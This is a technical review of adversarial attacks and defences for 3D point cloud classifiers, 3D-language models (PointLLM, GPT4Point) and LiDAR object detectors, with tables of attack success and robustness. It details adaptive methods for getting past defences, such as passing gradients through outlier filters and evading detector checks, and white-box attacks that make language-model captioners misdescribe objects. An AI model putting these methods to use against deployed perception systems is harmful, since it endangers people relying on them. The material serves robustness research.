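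Most of CoSA's gain over a version with neither the mixture of typical shapes nor the shared directions comes from the mixture. When attacks made on PointNet were tested on DGCNN, the version with neither succeeded 27.4% of the time. Adding the mixture raised this to 52.3%, and adding the shared directions as well raised it to 55.1%. But rebuilding an object from five typical shapes changes it even without an attack. Classifying the rebuilt objects before any adversarial change would show how many errors come from the reconstruction.

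The success rate of CoSA attacks transferred from PointNet to DGCNN rose to only 58.1% when the budget increased from 0.18 to 0.45, so the budget isn't CoSA's main constraint. OPS reached 97.1% on the same pair at 0.18, but the CoSA tests did not include it. Comparing figures from separate papers is risky, because KNN's rate on this pair is 18.4% in 3DTAB and 6.0% in the CoSA tests, although both used ModelNet40 and a nominal budget of 0.18.

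### The limits of ModelNet40

Most of these results are for small synthetic objects. A ModelNet40 cloud covers the whole surface of one complete object, with no noise or background, whereas a LiDAR scan of a street contains only the sides facing the sensor, with gaps and other objects in between. ModelNet40 also has far more objects in some classes than in others, and Xiang and colleagues attacked only objects from the ten largest classes.

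ScanObjectNN is closer to real use than ModelNet40 because its scans include noise, hidden parts and clutter. Every attack in the last table transferred better on ScanObjectNN, and KNN's average success rate tripled. The targets' ordinary errors on this harder dataset don't seem to explain the increase, because the figures evidently leave out objects that the target misclassified without an attack. The lowest success rates on ModelNet40 are around 1%, well below the targets' usual error rate. Tests on clean CAD models may therefore understate the danger of transfer attacks. They can also mislead about the relative strength of attacks, since KNN was 14 points behind PF-Attack on ModelNet40 but only 3 points behind on the real scans.

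Each ScanObjectNN sample is still a single indoor object, again reduced to 1,024 points. The classifier therefore doesn't have to find the object in a scene.

### Models that describe 3D objects in words

PointLLM and GPT4Point connect a point cloud encoder to a language model, so a user can ask what an object is or request a description. Their input is a cloud of 8,192 coloured points. Liu and Cheung attacked both with full access to each model, using ModelNet40 and 3,000 objects from Objaverse, a larger and more varied 3D dataset.

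The vision attack changes the features that the encoder passes to the language model. Its untargeted form minimizes their cosine similarity to the original features, and its targeted form moves them towards the features of another object. The caption attack works on the final text, making the correct description less likely or a chosen one more likely. Both attacks use HiT-ADV's smoothing and run for ten rounds of 100 steps. After each round, the penalty on deformation is raised if the attack has succeeded and lowered if it has failed.

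The table gives success rates when the models name the object in free text, with ModelNet40 first and Objaverse second. GPT-4 judged whether each answer named the right kind of object.

| Model and attack | Any wrong answer | One chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, vision | 85.4% / 91.4% | 14.1% / 15.5% |
| PointLLM, caption | 82.6% / 69.7% | 12.1% / 13.4% |
| GPT4Point, vision | 92.9% / 93.7% | 17.9% / 20.0% |
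| GPT4Point, caption | 91.7% / 78.2% | 17.1% / 20.8% |

Longer descriptions were also vulnerable. GPT-4 scored each model's caption from 0 to 100 by how many attributes it matched in a human-written caption. The vision attack reduced GPT4Point's score from 48.4 to 9.9 and PointLLM's from 46.6 to 26.4. The targeted caption attack raised GPT4Point's score against the attacker's chosen caption from 4.2 to 27.7, but PointLLM's only from 4.0 to 9.6.

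Liu and Cheung conclude that 3D models resist targeted attacks better than models that combine images with language. They attribute this to the encoder, whose features respond irregularly to changes in the points. With no limit on changes to the points, the targeted caption attack succeeded only 16% to 24% of the time, compared with 49% to 85% when they altered the encoder's output directly.

The attack's failure in the test without limits is better evidence of a weak attack than of a robust model. An attacker who may move the points anywhere could rearrange them into the target object, which the model would then recognise about as often as it normally does. The attack didn't find this solution or any other. Athalye and colleagues list the failure of an unlimited attack among the signs of obfuscated gradients, which an irregular encoder could cause even if nobody designed it as a defence.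 Point clouds don't inherently prevent targeted attacks, since Xiang and colleagues' attack on PointNet always reached its target class.

The comparison with images is also indirect, because Liu and Cheung ran no image attacks and relied on earlier studies. Those studies do show that image attacks succeed more easily. Zhang and colleagues steered commercial image models by running plain PGD on public substitute models, whereas the 3D attacks used the gradients of the model they were attacking and still mostly missed their targets. Repeating the 3D attacks with more steps, random restarts or a gradient-free search would test whether the difference persists.

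Liu and Cheung leave black-box attacks to future work. They also leave out models that answer questions about whole rooms, because many of these rely on a separate segmentation network and precomputed features, which prevent gradients from the answer from reaching the original points.

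## Defending point cloud classifiers

Liu and colleagues concluded in 2019 that point cloud classifiers are easier to defend than image classifiers. Their main evidence was the success of a simple filter that deletes stray points. On 16 classes with distinctive shapes, their ten-step attack fooled PointNet on 74.2% of objects without the filter and 16.2% with it.

### Deleting stray points

Outlier removal relies on the fairly even spacing of points sampled from a surface. For each point $i$, the filter computes $d_i$, the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours. It then takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances over the whole cloud and deletes every point with

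$$d_i > \mu + \alpha\sigma$$

Liu and colleagues used $k=10$ and $\alpha=1$. Suppose the typical distance in a 1,024-point cloud is 0.04, and an attack leaves one point 0.5 away from its neighbours. The threshold is about 0.055, so the filter deletes the stray point. But if an attacker roughens the whole surface until every $d_i$ doubles, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ double too, so the filter deletes the same points as before.

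The filter made PointNet misclassify 2.6% of the unaltered objects it had previously got right. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate only to 37.1%, but that attack used the adversarially trained model's own gradients. Liu and colleagues describe no attack that took the filter into account, so the lower success rate against the filter doesn't show that it is the better defence. In a transfer test, examples made on the ordinary PointNet fooled the adversarially trained one on about 9% of all objects. Adversarial training therefore did better than the filter against an attacker who doesn't know the defence.

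### Passing a gradient through point removal

DUP-Net, also from 2019, adds a second stage. After the filter deletes the outliers, a network called PU-Net generates new points to make the cloud dense again. Naderi and Bajić describe the result as an approximation of the original cloud. DUP-Net kept 84.5% accuracy on adversarial examples made against PointNet without the defense.

Sun and colleagues attacked the whole pipeline. PU-Net is an ordinary network, so gradients pass through it. The filter is the obstacle, because a point either stays or goes and there is no slope to follow. Their solution was to treat the filter as a fixed mask within each step of the attack:

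1. Run the filter on the current cloud and record which points survive.
2. Pass the survivors through PU-Net and PointNet and compute the loss.
3. Send the gradient back through both networks to the surviving points. Deleted points get no gradient from the classifier.
4. Move the points and run the filter again, since different points may now survive.

The gradient does not account for the fact that moving a point may cause the filter to delete it, but the attack can correct for this as it runs. Its loss also penalises the size of the change, so when a point is deleted, only this penalty still acts on it. The penalty moves the point back towards its original position, where it is likely to pass the filter again.

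The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 for attacks aimed at one, two or all three parts of the pipeline.

| Attack aimed at | PointNet | PU-Net + PointNet | Full DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% |
| PointNet | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% |
| PU-Net + PointNet | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% |
| Full DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Each attack reduces the accuracy of the model it was designed against to zero, but is weaker when the defender adds a component that the attack didn't account for. The original 84.5% therefore reflects an attack that didn't account for the filter.

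The type of attack also mattered. The first three attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, which a cleaning step can easily undo, whereas PGD uses the whole perturbation budget. With changes limited to 0.01 per coordinate, about 2 cm on a 4.5 m car, PGD reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%.

### Attacking a built-in detector

GvG-PointNet++ (2020) checks the network's internal features for signs of an attack. Its last grouping stage describes 128 local patches of the object, and the network learns to predict the object's centre from each patch. If a prediction misses the true centre by more than 0.08, the network discards that patch.

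The designers had run PGD on the classification loss alone, and the discarded patches blocked part of its gradient. Sun and colleagues tried two other losses. One raises the classification loss while keeping the predicted centres accurate, so that the altered patches pass the check. The other only makes the predicted centres wrong, so the network discards so many patches that too little remains to classify. The L2 budgets in the table are averages per coordinate.

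| What the attack raises | 0.01 per coordinate | 0.05 per coordinate | L2, 0.08 | L2, 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss (original test) | 30.6% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 15.4% |
| Classification loss, with accurate centres | 20.1% | 2.2% | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Error in the centres | 17.9% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 2.7% |

The original attack's L2 results already looked suspicious, because quadrupling the budget reduced accuracy by only ten points. This suggests that the attack was not using the larger budget effectively.

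Both defences closely resemble image defences. Sun and colleagues compare DUP-Net to ME-Net, a defence that deletes pixels and reconstructs the image, which Tramèr and colleagues had broken with an adaptive attack. They compare GvG-PointNet++ to MagNet, which uses neural networks to detect altered images. The fixed mask is a variant of a technique that Athalye and colleagues used against image-cleaning defences. Published defences for point clouds, like those for images, often fail against adaptive attacks.

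### Why pooling matters in adversarial training

Sun and colleagues adversarially trained PointNet using 7-step PGD on the point coordinates, with a budget of 0.05, and tested it with 200-step PGD. They found that robustness depends heavily on the pooling step, which combines the features of all the points into one description of the object.

Suppose three points have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 for some feature. Max pooling returns 0.7, sum pooling 1.4 and median pooling 0.5. Each result is a weighted sum of the sorted values, with weights (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0) respectively. The weights also determine how much of the gradient each point receives, which affects both steps of adversarial training: generating adversarial examples and training the classifier on them.

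- With max pooling, only one point per feature receives any gradient. In a cloud of 1,024 points, the other 1,023 teach the network nothing about that feature.
- With median pooling, the attack makes slow progress. If it raises the middle value from 0.5 to 1.0, the median rises only to 0.7, because another point takes over the middle place. Seven steps therefore produce weak training examples.
- With sum pooling, every point receives a gradient, but altered points count as much as the rest, and the network finds it harder to tell shapes apart.

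Sorting-based pooling learns the weights from data instead. For each feature, FSPool learns one weight per position in the sorted list. DeepSym, which Sun and colleagues propose, replaces the weights with a small five-layer network that all the features share. It also transforms the features before sorting, because the preceding layer sets about half of them to zero, which makes the order unstable.

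| Pooling in PointNet | No attack | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Max (the default) | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Attention (one learned weight per point) | 73.5% | 22.1% |
| FSPool | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Sun and colleagues' headline accuracy for DeepSym is 47.0%, but that is with 20-step training, which gives max pooling about 18.5%. DeepSym's advantage is large either way. They also ran three black-box attacks with 2,000 queries per object, which left DeepSym with 72% to 73% accuracy, far more than PGD did. This is expected without gradient masking, although the black-box attacks may have been weak because they used so few queries.

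Factors other than pooling also affect robustness. In a later study described below, an adversarially trained PointNet kept 40.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. Its training also used self-supervision, which means learning from data without labels.

### Classifiers that look for neighbours

In *PointDP*, Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022) found a more serious problem with adversarial training. DGCNN and the transformer PCT repeatedly select each point's nearest neighbours. The gradient measures how the output depends on the selected neighbours, but not how the output would change if a small shift in the points led to different neighbours being selected. Black-box attacks such as SPSA and Nattack estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, so their estimates include this effect.

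| Adversarially trained classifier | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | SPSA | Nattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.8% | 52.1% | 40.5% | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| DGCNN | 90.6% | 67.4% | 56.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| PCT | 89.7% | 51.3% | 47.2% | 11.4% | 6.5% |

DGCNN looks like the most robust of the three classifiers under PGD, but it fails almost completely under the black-box attacks. PointNet, which doesn't search for neighbours, shows no such gap. Adversarial training has survived adaptive attacks better than any other defence for image classifiers, but whether it protects a point cloud classifier depends on the architecture, and a white-box test alone can't establish that it does.

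### Five later defences

Papers on five newer defences report much higher accuracy under attack. Ji and colleagues combined several existing techniques in their 2023 benchmark, and Sun, Nie and colleagues cleaned point clouds with a diffusion model. *PWAVEP* filters out rapid variations in the surface. *APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to cancel the attacker's changes. MRPD, from *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds a few learned inputs to a 3D model.

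| Defence | Undefended, under attack | Defended, under attack | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' recipe | 67.1% | 83.5% | Neither the model's parameters nor the defence |
| PointDP | mostly 0% | 71% to 79% | Classifier and defence |
| PWAVEP | 0% to 8% | 66% to 90% | Classifier only |
| APC | 6% to 41% | 83% to 85% | Classifier only |
| MRPD | 21.1% | 72.6% | The defended model |

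All the figures are for ModelNet40, but the attacks and classifiers differ, so the rows don't rank the defences.

### The benchmark's combined recipe

Ji and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely have access to a model's parameters. In their benchmark, the attacker generates all the adversarial examples on a separate PointNet and knows nothing about the defence. The defence combines outlier removal, a reconstruction network called ConvONet, and hybrid training. Hybrid training divides each class into equal parts and applies a different attack to each, adding 200 points, deleting 300 or shifting points by up to 0.20. It contributes the most, and combining it with outlier removal alone works almost as well as using all three.

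Undefended classifiers keep 67.1% accuracy on average, so the gain is 16.4 points. It is much larger under PGD, the benchmark's strongest attack, where PointNet's accuracy rises from 34.3% to 76.7%. But the recipe begins with the same outlier filter as DUP-Net, and none of the benchmark's attacks account for that filter, so the results are evidence only about transfer attacks.

Some of the leaderboard's entries also look wrong. For four of the eight classifiers, hybrid training and IF-Defense (an older method that combines outlier removal with reconstruction) have the same scores to two decimal places under two attacks. Defences this different are very unlikely to match eight times by chance, so hybrid training's 1-point lead over IF-Defense means little.

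### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. PointDP uses one to clean suspicious point clouds. It first adds a small amount of random noise, equivalent to 10 of the model's 200 steps, to obscure the attacker's changes. The model then removes the noise, guided by a summary of the shape that another network computes from the attacked cloud. This cleaning lowers accuracy on unaltered objects by an average of 4.9 percentage points.

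Sun, Nie and colleagues tested their defence, PointDP, more thoroughly than most designers of 3D defences test theirs. They approximated gradients through the denoising process, averaged over its random noise, attacked the summary that guides the denoising, and ran SPSA and Nattack. The strongest of these adaptive attacks left six classifiers with 71% to 79% accuracy.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, the adaptive tests used only 128 objects, so each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. Second, knowing the defence hardly helped the attacker. At a budget of 0.05, adaptive PGD left accuracy only 1 to 2 points lower than PGD on the bare classifier did. AdvPC, an older attack that ignored the defence, did more damage to PointNet than the adaptive attack, leaving accuracy at 69.7% rather than 77.1%. An attacker who knows more should not do worse, so the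 approximate gradients may be poor. Sun, Nie and colleagues themselves say that PointDP relies on obfuscated gradients and that a stronger attack might break it.

PointDP did less well in later tests. *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024) found that it performed substantially worse under PGD and AdvPC than under other attacks. The paper proposes adding self-training, in which the classifier keeps adapting to the cleaned point clouds during use. The combination performed better than PointDP alone, including under SPSA and Nattack.

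Among other diffusion defences, *PCLD* (2024) purifies layer by layer, and *Ada3Diff* (2022) estimates how distorted a cloud is and sets the amount of noise accordingly. *Ada3Diff* reports that more noise and repeated cleaning helped against a 100-step adaptive PGD attack. In the PWAVEP tests, however, a reimplementation of Ada3Diff protected PointNet unevenly even against attacks that did not account for the defence, with accuracy of 82.2% under one attack and 51.1% under another.

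### Filtering out rapid variation

PWAVEP links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and treats the coordinates as a signal on the resulting graph. The signal changes slowly between neighbours where the surface bends smoothly (low frequency) and quickly where it is rough (high frequency). The paper argues that attackers who want to stay unnoticed favour high frequencies, because small movements in opposite directions largely cancel out and preserve the overall shape.

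The defence ranks points by how strongly their high-frequency components affect the classifier's loss and by how unusual their spacing is. It deletes the top 1%, about 10 points in a cloud of 1,024. For the next 9%, it removes the most influential high-frequency component and rebuilds the cloud. The defence needs no training and lowers accuracy on unaltered objects by about 1 percentage point.

The threat model gives the attacker full access to the classifier, but the paper reports no attack on the filter itself, so PWAVEP's gains over other defences have been shown only against attackers who are unaware of it. An attacker who knew about the filter could use lower frequencies and accept a more visible change. The existing results are some evidence that this would work, since HiT-ADV, which makes smooth dents in the surface, left the lowest accuracy on three of the four classifiers, including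 66.5% on PointNet.

### Cancelling the attack with a small network

APC computes a correction for each point from its neighbours and the shape of the whole object, and adds it to the point's coordinates. Jung and colleagues train it on pairs of clean and attacked clouds so that the corrected cloud lies close to the clean one, produces similar features in the classifier and receives the right label. Training covers three attacks: one shifts points close to their neighbours, one makes smooth dents and one deletes points. When trained on only one attack, APC scored 86.2% against that attack and 74.8% against others. With APC trained on all three, PointNet averaged 84.7% over eleven attacks.

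APC takes 0.002 seconds per object, compared with 3.2 for IF-Defense. On real scans from ScanObjectNN, IF-Defense reduced PointNet's accuracy on unaltered objects from 80.4% to 43.3%, while accuracy was 80.6% with APC.

In the same tests, seven years after its release, DUP-Net scored 72.3% on PointNet, although Sun and colleagues had long since reduced it to zero. The attacks apparently targeted the classifier without its defence, so the results don't distinguish a working defence from one that is already broken. The adversarially trained PointNet lost only 0.1 points under PGD, which also suggests that the attack was weak or aimed at another model.

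APC should be easier to attack than DUP-Net because, apart from an initial outlier filter, it is a small network that passes gradients directly to the points. The attack on PU-Net and PointNet shows what can happen when an attacker computes gradients through such a network. Until someone tries this on APC, its lead over other defences is unproven.

### Borrowing robustness from images and text

The robust image backbones that improved detection and segmentation have no established equivalent in 3D. Gu and colleagues try to provide one using three teacher models. One is an image encoder that receives depth maps of the object, on the premise that changes designed to fool a 3D model often lose their effect in a 2D view. The others are a text encoder and a larger 3D model that processes the clean point cloud.

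The student is a 3D model whose parameters stay fixed. Training adjusts only its prompts, which are ten extra inputs to the point cloud encoder and three to the text encoder. The student learns to match a teacher's features only when the correct class is among that teacher's top predictions. During training, the weights given to the 3D and image teachers rise to about 55 and 47, while the text teacher's stays near 1. The teachers are needed only during training, so the defence adds no computation afterwards.

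On ModelNet40, MRPD averages 72.6% under eight white-box attacks, compared with 65.9% for adversarial training. On ScanObjectNN, the averages are 67.4% and 64.2%. The prompts are part of the model, so a white-box attacker can in principle compute gradients through the whole defence. This makes the test fairer than those used for PWAVEP and APC.

But the white-box attacks appear to be too weak. On ModelNet40, transfer attacks from another model reduced MRPD's average accuracy further, to 65.7%, and were more effective in six of the eight cases. Under AdvPC, for example, accuracy was 40.0% with full access to the model and 26.4% without it. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. The adversarially trained baseline shows the same pattern, so neither average reliably measures robustness, and MRPD's 6.7-point advantage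 is unproven. SPSA or Nattack would be a good next test, since they exposed the problem in DGCNN.

### Is 3D easier to defend?

Liu and colleagues gave three reasons for their 2019 claim. Clean clouds have regular spacing, so a defender can recognise points that don't fit. Max pooling ignores many points, so gradient-based attacks leave those points unchanged, and the classifier can use them once the filter has deleted the altered ones. A defender can also delete points without destroying the shape, which is harder to do with pixels.

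All three describe what happens when the attacker doesn't anticipate the defence. An attacker who runs the filter at every step can keep the spacing regular enough to pass, and the gradient then reaches the points that take over. Attackers can also delete the most informative points. The variety of attacks makes defence harder too, because training against one type often gives little protection against another.

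The claim has more support if it is limited to transfer attacks. Point cloud classifiers start from a better position against these, averaging 67.1% without any defence in Ji and colleagues' benchmark. But the benchmark predates OPS, a transfer attack that fooled eight undefended classifiers 96% of the time with shifts of up to 0.18, slightly more than the benchmark's limit of 0.16. Testing the benchmark's defences against OPS at the 0.16 limit would show how much of this advantage remains.

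## Testing and defending LiDAR object detectors

Adversarially trained DGCNN appeared robust to PGD because its gradient doesn't account for how a small shift changes a point's neighbours. Similarly, the gradients of LiDAR detectors that group points into voxels don't account for how a shift changes that grouping, which makes many of the published robustness figures for these detectors hard to trust.

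Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, tested eight detectors on the driving datasets KITTI and Waymo. Their main attack uses 40 steps of PGD and moves each point by up to 10 cm. Another attack deletes 2% of the points, and a third adds a few hundred. They report the mAP ratio, which is the mAP under attack divided by the mAP on clean data.

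### Why PGD goes wrong on voxels

Many voxel detectors start by replacing the points in each occupied voxel $V$ with their average:

$$f_V = \frac{1}{N_V}\sum_{p_i\in V} p_i \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{N_V}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_V}$$

The gradient is the same for every point in the voxel, so PGD can only move them all in the same direction by the same amount.

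The second problem arises when the attack moves points across a voxel boundary. Suppose a voxel runs from 1.00 m to 1.05 m along one axis and holds points at 1.01 and 1.04, with an average of 1.025. According to the gradient, a higher average would raise the loss, so the attack moves both points up by 3 cm, to 1.04 and 1.07. If the detector keeps the old grouping, the average becomes 1.055, which lies outside the voxel. If it groups the points again, as it would with a real scan, the first point stays in the original voxel and the second falls in the next one, so the network receives two occupied voxels with averages of 1.04 and 1.07. The network also uses the positions of occupied voxels, and the gradient contained no information about the new one.

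Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested attacks with and without regrouping on SECOND, a detector whose voxels are 5 cm wide and 10 cm high. Without regrouping, SECOND kept 98.6% of its clean score under a 10 cm attack. With regrouping, a 7 cm attack raised the score to 103.2% of the clean score, and a 10 cm attack lowered it only to 93.8%. They then reversed every step, moving the points in the direction that should have reduced the loss. At 10 cm, this lowered the score from 69.6 to 49.3 mAP, or 70.8% of the clean score.

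An attacker can always leave the scan unchanged, so the most damaging change within the budget can't improve a detector's performance. A ratio above 100% therefore means that the attack failed to find the worst case. A ratio of 101% could be chance, since mAP doesn't track the loss exactly. But the reversed attack was more damaging at all six budgets from 0.5 to 10 cm, so the gradient was a misleading guide to the regrouped scan. Zhang, Hou and Yuan, who discovered the reversed attack's effect by experiment, suggest that regrouping breaks up the attack's pattern. That could explain why the ordinary attack has little effect, but not why the reversed one works.

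The table gives SECOND's mAP ratio under 10 cm PGD attacks, with regrouping.

| Voxel width and height | Ordinary direction | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm, 10 cm | 93.8% | 70.8% |
| 10 cm, 20 cm | 101.1% | 74.2% |
| 16 cm, 40 cm | 93.6% | 97.4% |
| 20 cm, 40 cm | 89.6% | 101.8% |

Reversing the gradient stops working as an attack at larger voxel sizes because fewer points change voxel. A point that moves 4 cm sideways leaves a 5 cm voxel 80% of the time, but a 20 cm voxel only 20% of the time. The gradient is then a more accurate guide to the effect of moving points, so reversing it helps the detector. But the ordinary attack lowers the score by only a tenth at 20 cm, and neither direction changes it much at 16 cm. This is not evidence that 16 cm voxels are safe, because points in a voxel still share one gradient and many still cross boundaries.

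A tester should at least run both directions and report the lower score. A better remedy is to give the attack a usable gradient, as *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) did early on by replacing the non-differentiable preprocessing in Baidu's Apollo driving system with a differentiable approximation. Black-box methods such as SPSA would also pick up the effect of a point moving to another voxel.

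### Are voxel detectors more robust?

Zhang, Hou and Yuan used regrouping and reversed steps for the rest of their study. They conclude that voxel detectors generally resist shifted points better than detectors that process raw points. The table gives the mAP ratio on KITTI at 10 cm for direct PGD and for PGD examples transferred from the point-based detector PointRCNN and from a PointNet++ trained for segmentation. The last column gives the lowest ratio under any of their point-shifting attacks, including one-step attacks and examples from detectors trained on Waymo.

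| Detector | Direct | From PointRCNN | From segmentation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND (voxels) | 70.8% | 49.8% | 48.1% | 41.9% |
| Voxel R-CNN (voxels) | 80.2% | 58.5% | 60.0% | 47.8% |
| Part-A² (voxels) | 75.1% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 44.1% |
| PDV (voxels) | 61.6% | 59.7% | 61.7% | 48.9% |
| PV-RCNN (voxels and points) | 49.8% | 50.7% | 43.2% | 37.7% |
| PointPillars (pillars) | 7.3% | 81.3% | 80.2% | 7.3% |
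| 3DSSD (points) | 19.1% | 55.5% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| PointRCNN (points) | 14.4% | – | 56.9% | 14.4% |

Adversarial examples made on PointRCNN damaged all four voxel detectors more than direct attacks with full knowledge of the model did. Athalye and colleagues describe this as a warning sign that a white-box attack is weak. Another of their signs is a one-step attack that does more damage than an iterative one. This happened with PDV, which a one-step attack reduced to 59.4% and 40-step PGD only to 61.6%. Zhang, Hou and Yuan acknowledge that direct attacks on voxel detectors are weak, but they still rank these detectors as more robust.

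The lowest scores support that ranking, but with a smaller gap than the direct attacks suggest. The examples from the segmentation model don't support it, since they left the two point-based detectors with scores of 57% to 62% and the four voxel detectors with 47% to 62%. The point-based detectors' very low scores come from direct PGD, which works well on them and poorly on voxels, so they may seem less robust partly because they are easier to test.

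PointPillars is unusual in that direct PGD almost destroys its performance while transferred examples barely affect it. Zhang, Hou and Yuan traced this to the way it describes points. Besides its coordinates, each point carries its distance from the centre of its pillar and from the average of the pillar's points. Removing both distances raised the ratio under attack from 7.3% to 64.3%, while changing the pillar width between 8 and 20 cm made little difference. The distances are probably vulnerable because a 10 cm shift barely changes a coordinate of 30 m but can completely change an offset of a few centimetres. The ratio doesn't show how much removing the distances reduces clean accuracy.

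Model size had little effect on robustness. SECOND and PointRCNN are similar in size, with 5.3 and 4.0 million parameters, but SECOND keeps 70.8% under direct attack while PointRCNN keeps 14.4%. Clean accuracy did not predict robustness either, since PDV has the best clean score of the eight detectors but keeps less than SECOND under direct PGD.

### Deleted and added points

The deletion attack removes the points with the largest gradients, in ten rounds. Deleting 2% of the scan left the detectors with 48% to 68% of their clean scores. Deleting points chosen using PDV's gradients left each of the other seven detectors with 44% to 53%, less than when the attack used the detector's own gradients. Deletion therefore transfers very well, and the size of a detector's own gradients is a poor guide to which points matter most.

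Adding 164 points was a weaker attack and left 82% on average. For SECOND, the ratio was 85.5% when each added point could move by up to 0.3 m, 77.0% at 0.5 m and 86.7% at 1 m. The 1 m limit allows every placement that the 0.5 m limit does, so the attack at 1 m failed to find better placements that were available to it. Zhang, Hou and Yuan suggest that added points drift away from the sensitive regions. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, found the same pattern when they added 300 points, with SECOND at 65.3% for 0.5 m and 71.1% for 0.7 m. Keeping the most damaging placement found at any distance would fix the problem.

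### Nine defences and an attacker who knows them

Zhang, Hou and Yuan evaluated nine defences. Seven process the scan before detection: flipping it, rotating it by 22.5 degrees, enlarging it by 2.5%, rounding coordinates to the nearest centimetre, adding noise, keeping a random 95% of the points, and deleting outliers. The other two change the training, one with general data augmentation and the other with adversarial examples.

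The table shows the average mAP ratio of the eight detectors under the 10 cm PGD attack. In the adaptive test, the attacker computed each step on the transformed scan and, for random noise, averaged the gradient over several noisy copies.

| Defence | Attacker unaware | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | – |
| Rotation | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Flipping | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| Enlarging | 54.1% | 47.5% |
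| Random 95% of points | 51.7% | 47.5% |
| Noise | 48.5% | 45.9% |
| Rounding | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Outlier removal | 47.8% | 44.2% |

With data augmentation the ratio was 47.9%, so it made no real difference against shifted points. Rotation raised PointPillars' ratio from 7.3% to 59.5%, but the adaptive attack brought it back down to 7.7%. Rotating the scan moves points into different pillars and changes their offsets, which makes an attack fitted to the old ones less effective. An attacker can get around this by rotating the scan before fitting the attack. As with point cloud classifiers, the defences worked only against attackers who didn't know about them.

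### Adversarial training and BAFT

Adversarial training gave much larger gains. Zhang, Hou and Yuan trained with one attack step and a 5 cm budget, then tested with 40-step PGD at 10 cm. They also propose balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), which trains on clean and adversarial scans together and gives more weight to whichever has the higher loss. It first turns the two losses into shares:

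$$p_{\text{clean}} = \frac{e^{-L_{\text{clean}}}}{e^{-L_{\text{clean}}}+e^{-L_{\text{adv}}}}, \qquad p_{\text{adv}} = 1-p_{\text{clean}}$$

Each loss then gets the weight $-(1-p)^2\ln p + 0.5$, where the constant 0.5 keeps either weight from falling to zero, and BAFT rescales the two weights to add up to 1. If the clean loss is 1 and the adversarial loss is 2, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the final weights are 0.30 and 0.70.

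The table gives mAP on KITTI for six of the eight detectors, with the clean score first and the score under attack second.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.6 / 49.3 | 65.6 / 85.0 | 70.4 / 77.3 |
| PDV | 75.9 / 46.8 | 71.7 / 87.6 | 74.3 / 76.6 |
| Part-A² | 74.9 / 56.2 | 72.7 / 83.3 | 74.1 / 82.1 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.0 / 35.4 | 73.3 / 60.5 | 75.2 / 67.5 |
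| PointPillars | 67.2 / 4.9 | 64.7 / 47.2 | 65.2 / 44.9 |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 / 10.5 | 70.9 / 38.4 | 72.3 / 35.2 |

After adversarial training, SECOND, PDV and Part-A² score 11 to 19 points higher under attack than on clean scans. The attack helps them, so these scores can't measure robustness. This may be because the attack computes its gradient from the true boxes, so the direction in which the points move contains information about where the objects are. A detector trained on one-step attacks can learn to use this information. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues observed the same effect in image classifiers in 2016 and called it label leaking. An attack based on the detector's own predictions instead of the true boxes would show whether label leaking happens here.

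The gains of PointPillars and PointRCNN are more believable, because PGD works on both detectors when they are undefended and their scores under attack stay well below their clean scores. But the tests included no black-box attack on the trained detectors, the kind that exposed the problem with DGCNN. The existing adversarial examples from PointRCNN and the segmentation model would be an easy first test.

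BAFT's benefit on clean data is better established. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan trained with deleted points, all eight detectors scored higher on clean scans, by 0.6 to 4.8. SECOND's score also rose by 3.1 on scans with missing laser beams and by 0.9 in simulated snow. With added points, ordinary adversarial training roughly halved the clean scores of 3DSSD (from 71.5 to 36.0) and PointRCNN (from 72.6 to 36.9), while BAFT lowered them less, to 54.7 and 63.1.

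### Old and new detectors compared

In July 2026, Chandorkar and colleagues compared two older detectors, CenterPoint and PointPillars, with two newer ones, FocalFormer3D and PillarNeSt, to see whether newer designs are safer. FocalFormer3D uses voxels and a transformer that looks for objects the first pass missed. PillarNeSt uses pillars and a backbone pre-trained on images.

Three of their attacks shift, add or delete points to lower the detector's confidence, calculated from the class probability and the box's overlap with the object. A fourth suppresses the internal features that contribute most to detection and amplifies the rest. The fifth, LiDAttack, is a black-box search based on a genetic algorithm. The table gives the relative drop in AP for cars on nuScenes.

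| Detector | Shifted | Added | Deleted | Features | LiDAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (voxels, older) | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% | 16.6% | −0.1% |
| FocalFormer3D (voxels, newer) | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 17.5% | 0.3% |
| PointPillars (pillars, older) | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
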